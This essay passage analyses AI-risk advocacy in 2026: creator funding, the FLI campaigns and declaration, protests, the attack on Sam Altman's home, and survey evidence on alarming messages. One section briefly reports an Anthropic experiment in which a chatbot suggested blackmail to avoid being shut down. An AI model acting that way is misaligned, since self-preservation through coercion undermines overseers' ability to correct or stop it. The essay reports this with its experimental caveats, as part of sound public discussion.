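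A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged the industry to adopt such limits. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

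OpenAI had raised a similar idea in early 2023, when it wrote that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. FLI quoted the passage in the pause letter and added, "That point is now." OpenAI's leaders put forward their own proposal more than three years later, and they have not yet bound the company to it.

### Who sounds alarming now?

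In 2014 the best-known warnings came from a philosopher, a physicist and a businessman, and many of the people who built AI systems told them to calm down. In 2026 the people giving warnings included Coxon, who had trained the models himself, and Hubinger, who was in charge of research on aligning them. Other researchers shared their concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Yann LeCun, who tried to reassure Musk over dinner in 2014, is still not worried and now runs his own AI company.

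Speakers can therefore no longer be divided into the alarming and the technical. Hubinger's post was short and vivid, with an exclamation mark after its mention of all humans dying, and critics would have called it alarmist if a campaigner had written it. FLI's campaigners, meanwhile, had published footnotes and a list of policies.

A technical job still affects what a speaker is likely to know. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his statement that it has none deserves a lot of weight. His 10% estimate deserves less, because there are no past cases to calculate it from. The Next Web rightly called it a personal estimate and noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower.

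Technical expertise helps least in choosing a remedy, which is where the speakers now differ most. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Amodei wants to slow down but refuses to stop. Coxon would not keep working for either company, while Hubinger remains at Anthropic. To choose between these positions, people need to judge whether China would keep an agreement, whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, and whether companies would obey limits they wrote themselves. Alignment researchers have no special knowledge of these questions, and a diplomat or competition lawyer may well know more.

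## What do celebrities, influencers and protesters add, and what do they cost?

Anyone who wants governments to restrain AI companies needs the support of far more people than alignment researchers can reach. In early 2026, about a dozen video creators who covered subjects such as romance novels, climate change and tech tips met in Berkeley for advice on explaining AI catastrophe to their followers. The Washington Post reported on the event that April, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Jeffrey Ladish, who spoke there, had left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. He thought the subject now had plenty of research but too few people to explain it. He said outsiders don't know terms like "recursive self-improvement", so he tells people he meets in bars and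 airports, "I think we might all die," and they ask to hear more.

### Who pays the video makers

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, pays established creators to cover the subject. Its own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, drew 1.8 million.

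The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives grants instead. By April it had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI especially wants creators who will cover AI safety regularly. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about companies racing to replace people, harmful incidents, and how humanity could lose control of advanced AI.

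The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started, trains newer communicators. It offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend for eight weeks in San Francisco, and fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first 11 fellows made over 260 pieces, with an estimated 7 million views. The average was about 27,000 views, and the SciShow episode drew a quarter of the total. But Frame wanted fellows who would continue the work, and 60% of them later received money or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and similar groups. The second cohort, which *Meet the Fellows* introduces, has closer ties to the field. One fellow was to help MATS find recruits, and another to publicise research for the Center for AI Safety. Video makers can now get training, clients and grants from the same small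 network that researchers work in.

Some funders have tried to calculate what they get for their money. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share that viewers typically watch. He weighted the resulting minutes by how influential the audience is, how well the message comes across and how closely it matches the funder's values, then divided by the cost. On this measure, a dollar spent on a good channel bought 150 to 300 adjusted minutes. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8, or 24 after he adjusted for its mostly American audience. The weights are very subjective, and one creator replied that their score should have been 389 instead of 18. More seriously, the formula does not measure whether the message is true or whether viewers did anything after watching.

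### Scripts, titles and disclosure

FLI requires the creators it funds to disclose its support, although a rule on a website doesn't show how often they follow it. Disclosure also shows viewers who paid, but not what the presenter believes. Green told the Post that he takes every view of AI seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He clearly doesn't agree with ControlAI, but its money got the subject onto a channel that a large audience trusts about science.

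Other arrangements give the sponsor more control. Singh (2025), in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, proposed paying about 100 small creators $100 to $400 a video, depending on how many people watched it in the first week. He promised to let them choose how to present the material, but his team would supply talking points and "narrative hooks" and review each video before publication. The proposal did not require creators to tell viewers about the payment. Six days before the deadline, it had raised nothing, though ten creators were already making videos for him.

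Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a lot of money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly "Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026) retells her story. The firm had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera, and would not name its client. She refused. Her account is the only evidence for this. Nobody has identified the client, so it would be unfair to blame FLI or ControlAI.

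Supporters of the AI industry buy posts too. According to 虎嗅网, Nathan Leamer's group Build American AI pays creators $5,000 for an optimistic post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and most of the influencers did not disclose any payment. Model Republic published its data, but it is not a neutral source, because it belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that arranged to work with one of Frame's fellows that autumn.

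Payment by views rewards alarming titles, whether or not the sponsor wants them. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. A title has no room for the conditions of an experiment. In the blackmail tests, the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's acceptable options, and Anthropic had never seen the behaviour in real use. 虎嗅网 complains that headlines and short videos repeated the 96% blackmail rate without those conditions.

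ControlAI has made a smaller mistake of this kind. The headline on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, is that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This probably refers to the one-sentence statement of 2023, whose signatories wanted governments to give the two dangers comparable priority but did not say they were equally large.

### Famous signatories

Celebrities also help the subject reach people who don't read about AI. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry supported FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* brought the proposal to readers of an entertainment news site. The Verge's *A long list of public figures are calling for a ban* named Gordon-Levitt and will.i.am before Geoffrey Hinton, who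 won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI.

Gordon-Levitt wanted AI tools that cure diseases and strengthen national security, and asked whether AI also needed to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". His reasons for signing had little to do with extinction. Prince Harry wrote more generally that progress should be judged by "how wisely we steer". Neither man claimed to know how a superintelligence would behave, and their signatures are not evidence of how it would.

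Anthony Aguirre, who now heads FLI, offered a better defence of such endorsements when he said he thinks many people already hold these beliefs but don't feel free to say so. If he is right, an actor without expertise can help, because worried people may find it easier to speak once someone familiar has. The celebrities of 2025 also had more support from AI researchers than Musk did in 2014, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the same text.

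### Hands, jobs and children

FLI says much less about superintelligence in its largest appeal to the public. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced up to $8 million for the Protect What's Human campaign, more than FLI spent on all its media and outreach in 2025. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that $1.2 million would go to North Carolina, as much as FLI planned to give video makers nationwide in a year.

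The advertisement that FLI quoted at the launch praises "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and says that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. The launch also featured Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. People First, the public relations firm that runs the campaign, has advertised for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to take part.

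FLI presumably believes what it says about jobs and children. But the advertisement gives viewers no hint that its sponsor fears human extinction, which makes it much like the "watered-down version" that MIRI accused its colleagues of offering. FLI also could not control how reporters described the campaign. Aguirre called it "pro-human" and said it was not anti-tech, but the headline of Combs (2026) was *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI*.

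### The meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, most of them invited by FLI's Max Tegmark. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that they did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed optimistic principles for AI research at its 2017 conference. Emilia Javorsky of FLI said she had since noticed that companies came to dominate any discussion they joined, because of their size and money.

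The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. Even the least popular principle had the support of 94% of those present. By December 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, according to the declaration's website. The signatories range from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner and former presidential candidate, and they came with different aims:

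| Participant | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Randi Weingarten, American Federation of Teachers | Safeguards for AI in schools, and allies who could make lawmakers nervous |
| Michael Toscano, Institute for Family Studies | Protection for families and American workers from what he calls a "transhumanist project" |
| Alan Minsky, Progressive Democrats of America | Protection for communities before profits, and a fairer distribution of wealth |
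| Joe Allen, Humans First, formerly of Bannon's show *War Room* | A popular "pro-human" movement, which he said nobody could engineer |
| Anthony Aguirre, FLI | Public pressure on companies that the US government no longer restrained |

The declaration unites these people by treating AI as a threat to things they already valued. It opposes monopolies, chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, and legal personhood for machines, and it calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It never uses the word "extinction", but its third principle repeats, almost word for word, FLI's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. FLI therefore got teachers and evangelicals to endorse its most drastic demand without asking them to accept the argument behind it.

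The endorsement is fairly loose, because the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also carries a separate statement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation. The institute wants collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stresses the technology's limitations. Someone who mainly sees those limitations has little reason to fear AI that outwits humanity. FLI at first listed the AFL-CIO itself, the largest US union federation, as a signatory, and later had to correct this.

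FLI then polled 1,004 likely voters, and 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. The wording of the question favored that answer. The result suggests that the coalition's slogans are popular, but it doesn't show whether voters would accept slower economic growth or more expensive services to get what the declaration asks for.

### Who protests, and for what

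Protest groups make more specific demands. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. It relies on lawful demonstrations and lobbying. Stop AI, a smaller group based around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members practise nonviolent civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

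Stop AI's experience shows how hard it can be for a small group to enforce its own rules. In November 2025 it expelled one of its founders, saying that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It also told the police that it feared for the safety of people at AI companies.

A protest called Stop the AI Race, held outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, made a milder demand. The protesters wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did the same. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, was a Frame fellow. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, mostly white men. One sign used the phrase "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", an allusion to the reason OpenAI's board gave for dismissing Altman in 2023, which most people walking past would not have understood.

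Nate Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, spoke at the demonstration. Soares's presence was a marked change for MIRI, which two years earlier had planned to leave protests to others. The demonstration gave reporters something to cover, but so few people came that the companies could easily ignore it. Even a small protest may help moderate campaigners by making them seem more reasonable in comparison, which is one form of the radical flank effect.

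### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, but later released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

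The first suspect had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years, according to Transformer. The Post found that an online account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The accusation has some merit. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may come to see violence against its leaders as self-defence, and a campaign that reaches tens of millions of people will reach some who are unstable. Yudkowsky had already talked publicly about airstrikes, and John Sherman about burning down the labs, even if neither man was asking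 private citizens to attack anyone.

But one suspect's reading doesn't establish what caused the attack. Many people have read the same book or seen similar videos without harming anyone. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have described an existential threat for decades without the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. That is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners seldom say that a few named people may kill everybody within years. Lehane's company would also benefit if its critics toned down their warnings. Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the industry had helped to spread the same claim.

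The public reaction suggests that anger at AI executives also has other sources. Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack, some under their full names, apparently because they saw it as a blow against a billionaire. Others had similarly celebrated the man accused of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Most people in the AI safety community quickly condemned the attack.

Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit the suspect well, because he had already found a lawful protest group and spent a couple of years posting on its server. Campaigners have a duty to choose their words carefully, and to say that violence is wrong and would not work, since other companies would carry on. But they would be wrong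 to hide a danger they sincerely believe in because someone might respond with a crime.

### Broad grievances and a narrow message

Supporters of a mass movement argue that customers, workers, investors and voters have power over AI companies that researchers lack. Alex McCoy of Humans First doubts that conversations about extinction will bring even hundreds of people to a protest, and expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Sherman calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination. Singh, who grew up in India, wants more kinds of people involved for a different reason. He asks how a solution could benefit him if the people designing it don't know how he feels.

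Unions, churches and parents' groups would also bring some independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much. A teachers' union gets its income from members' dues, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. FLI has weakened this advantage a little by funding some of the organising. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* lists FLI grants to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece, and one for a project called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety".

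The coalition has already had some political success. Five days after publishing the declaration, FLI announced that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from AI. They will train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm, with a focus on chatbot companions. This may well help families, but it does nothing to slow the development of superintelligence.

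Such a broad coalition finds it harder to agree on legislation than on principles. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump who now works for Humans First, led a group to the Florida House speaker's office to demand a vote on DeSantis's AI bill. The bill would bar children from having accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's consent. Spitfire News reported that the bill's opponents include people who dislike age checks and digital identity documents. The declaration contains principles on both child protection and privacy, so people on either side of that dispute could have signed it. At a Humans First meeting in Manhattan, the organisers mentioned the bill only briefly and otherwise avoided these subjects.

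Opponents also try to give the coalition a party label. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that during that meeting David Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play". Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, blames the money on both sides for polarising the field. She says policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

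ControlAI has kept extinction at the centre of its message. Its *2025 Impact report* says that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians "without mincing words", and that more than 110 British lawmakers joined a coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat. These figures are ControlAI's own, and recognising a threat is a much weaker commitment than voting for a ban. Still, the figures suggest that campaigners can talk to politicians about superintelligence without first talking about jobs.

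Anton Leicht worries that popular causes will crowd out concern about extinction. That has not happened in the declaration, which kept the ban on superintelligence. The harder test will come if Congress offers strong protection for children and workers but no limits on the most advanced AI. Weingarten's union would have good reason to accept, and so would many of the parents who joined because of FLI's advertisements. FLI would then have to oppose a popular law that its campaign had helped bring about, or accept it and try to persuade the same people to keep campaigning against a danger the advertisements had not mentioned.

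## Do alarming messages work, and do they cost credibility?

FLI advertises about jobs and children because it expects those subjects to win more people over, while ControlAI and MIRI think the public can handle a plain warning about extinction. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement on the public and on AI experts. Their results are easier to follow if we separate a warning's effects on attention, belief and trust. A warning gets attention if people look at it or share it. It changes belief if they come to think a catastrophe is more likely or would be worse. It can also change how much they trust the speaker, and so whether they listen next time. There is a lot of evidence about attention, a fair amount about belief and very little about trust.

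### Attention

Alarming words attract viewers, as Drew Spartz found when he put "murder" in the title of a video. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he has since turned to video stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Sober warnings can spread too. One post in Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had 24.1 million views within two days, according to the copy in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). But a view can be counted when someone just scrolls past, and only about one view in 200 led to a like.

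People who notice a warning don't necessarily look into it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partners, found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through FLI's pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers call search data a limited measure, and their data ends about a year before Coxon's post.

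A campaign with a large, enthusiastic audience may also be reaching mostly people who were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before it began, they put the chance of AI causing extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The organisers had changed the wording a little, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably exists because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

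### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics have long argued that speculative scenarios distract society from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* repeats the charge. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

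One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about the harm AI does now or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

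The existential headlines changed readers' beliefs. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. These effects are small, which is hardly surprising for five headlines read once. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

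The same readers did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing those too. The main result in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

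This is good evidence that a few extinction stories don't make readers indifferent to present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is much weaker evidence about institutions, because funding, expertise and regulators' attention may work differently. Although a person can worry about extinction and privacy at once, a parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing to discuss one has no time left for the other.

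Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a single reading, so they can't say what months of such headlines would do. Across the three experiments they recorded 19 outcomes, from belief in conspiracies to signing a petition, but they didn't measure trust in the people who give the warnings.

### The theme that came last

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give every message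 high marks.

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest. Most demographic groups ranked it last or second last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The researchers conclude that it is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The scores are relative, so a theme comes last if people prefer the other five, even if it would have persuaded many of them on its own. Every participant saw messages, so the test can't show that any of the 18 persuaded anyone. Participants also only had to say what they found compelling, and weren't asked to sign anything.

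Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One odd message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the theme's messages as best about as often as worst. A better or worse sentence about extinction might likewise have changed the existential risk average. Still, existential risk did badly in so many groups that I doubt wording alone explains it.

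The paper offers three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first explanation doesn't fit well with their own results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet did moderately well.

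### How most people can worry about extinction and still rank it last

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). Yet this subject came last in the Seismic test.

The two results are compatible because people asked about their concerns can say they are concerned about everything. Suppose a parent rates her worry about chatbots and her children at 9 out of 10, about her job at 8, and about extinction at 7. Quinnipiac would count her as concerned about human survival, but in the Seismic test she would pick extinction as the least compelling of the three every time. She would also be answering a different question, since what worries her may not be what would get her to contact her representative. The Seismic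 researchers knew both facts, and cite several polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a magazine, around the start of June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is a little unfair, since some may have ranked AI third and others may see nothing a voter could do about it. But a politician who looked only at the 27% would badly overestimate how many votes depend on AI.

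Question wording also makes a large difference. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, almost double the share in The Argument's poll. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

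Concern also depends on both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be, so someone can be very concerned about human extinction while thinking it improbable. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 US voters separate questions about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Most polls don't separate the two, so their headline percentages are a poor guide to what the public expects to happen.

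### Before and after September 2026

Coxon's post and the warnings that followed gave pollsters a chance to see whether a burst of alarm changes opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in a February survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% did so in a poll of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a survey centre in Chicago. That poll ran from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after the post, and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

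So there is no sign of a surge. But the comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. If we leave out the people without an opinion, the February figure becomes 75% and the September figure 66%. That doesn't show that the warnings reassured people, because we can't detect a modest change in either direction by comparing two polls that differ this much in design.

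The public was already uneasy before the September warnings. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans' views of AI were souring as they used it more, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. If someone already thought in February that AI was moving too fast, a poll that only offers "too fast" can't show whether they have become more convinced. Any effect of the warnings may show up in how many voters rank AI among their top issues, which The Argument asked about in June.

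The AP-NORC poll is also relevant to the fear that alarm will turn AI into a partisan issue. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties, and about eight in ten adults overall, thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Labow found from the same poll that the parties were much further apart on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

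### What AI experts make of the warnings

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky worried most that alarm would put off AI researchers, whose help he needed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and then tried to change those beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's research.

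Field's best-known result is that 78% of the experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the detailed results give 77%). Experts could agree with this without expecting a catastrophe, just as an engineer can be concerned about bridges collapsing without expecting a particular bridge to fall. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements, which are compatible. These people think the danger deserves serious work and that others exaggerate it, so a technical message would probably suit them much better than a warning that everyone will die.

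Field also asked how well the experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. Sixty-three per cent knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the correlation is only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about the subject.

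Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly giving each expert one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary WIRED article that did not mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, and none of the texts had a significant effect. But only 87 people continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, and with groups that small, only a large change can be detected reliably.

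The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though again the differences weren't significant. If the preference is real, it could be due to Russell's reputation or to the text itself, because each excerpt had a different author. Field cites other evidence that researchers care about both the author and the content. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine-learning researchers preferred material that was technical, less philosophical and written by people in their own field.

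A few of the written comments suggest that alarm can damage credibility with this audience. One expert saw no evidence in the text, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another, in ruder terms, compared the extrapolations to those of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for confident predictions. Field selected these comments for the paper, so they don't show how common the reaction was.

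### One survey, two headlines

Most of the machine-learning researchers who answered Grace's 2016 survey attributed public concern about AI largely to misunderstandings. Grace has since led three more surveys, for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and news reports about AI risk often quote them. For the 2023 survey, the team contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 responded.

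One question asked researchers how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 researchers who received this version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Two other groups received slightly different versions. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%.

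The median and the mean are so far apart because a few people gave very high answers. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 30 answer 1%, 25 answer 5%, 20 answer 10%, 15 answer 30% and 10 answer 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is 16%. Forty-five of the researchers answer 10% or more. The ten highest answers contribute half of the mean. If those ten people answered 40% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 12%, but the median and the number answering 10% or more would stay the same.

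A newspaper could use the same 1,321 survey answers to print a calming headline, "Typical AI researcher puts risk of catastrophe at only 5%", or an alarming one based on the mean, "AI researchers see one in six chance of human extinction". The alarming headline omits half of the question, and some researchers may have been thinking of a world in which people survive but lose control of their future. The calming headline relies on the word "only", but 5% is a very high chance of a catastrophe this severe. A more cheerful headline could report that 68% of researchers in the survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

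The 2024 survey, which the team published in September 2026, gives some support to the alarming headline. Alexander reports that more than half of its 1,580 respondents gave AI catastrophe a chance of 10% or more, so the median is at least 10%. It might be wrong to say that the median researcher's estimate has doubled, because one of the three versions of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023, and the difference could come from the wording. A larger share, 72%, wanted more priority for safety research, and people can hold that view whatever probability they give.

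Critics have two main objections to the surveys. Scientific American objects to how the extinction question was framed, and others suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers both. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

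The most persuasive reply is that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to be activists, also gave a median of 5%. That largely rules out the idea that committed worriers produced the result. It doesn't show what the 85% of invitees who didn't respond think, although AI Impacts compared some of their characteristics with those of respondents. Women, for instance, were about a third less likely than average to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

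Also, few people are used to stating small probabilities, so some may write 5% when they mean something far less likely. AI Impacts itself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". The surveys are much better evidence of what people who work on AI think than of how dangerous it is. They refute the claim, common in 2015, that these people aren't worried about AI.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since one could support it because of a 2% risk and another could oppose it despite a 20% risk.

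### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

MIRI hopes that its demand for a shutdown will widen the range of what politicians can discuss, which would be a radical flank effect. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments on this effect with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, and also read about a second group in the same movement. When the second group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

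The effect came from the radical group's tactics, not its aims. This counts against MIRI's hope, because MIRI has a very radical aim but pursues it with books, briefings and lawful protest. These results suggest that a shutdown demand alone would do little for people who want audits. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, more closely resembles the groups in the experiments, but few people have heard of it.

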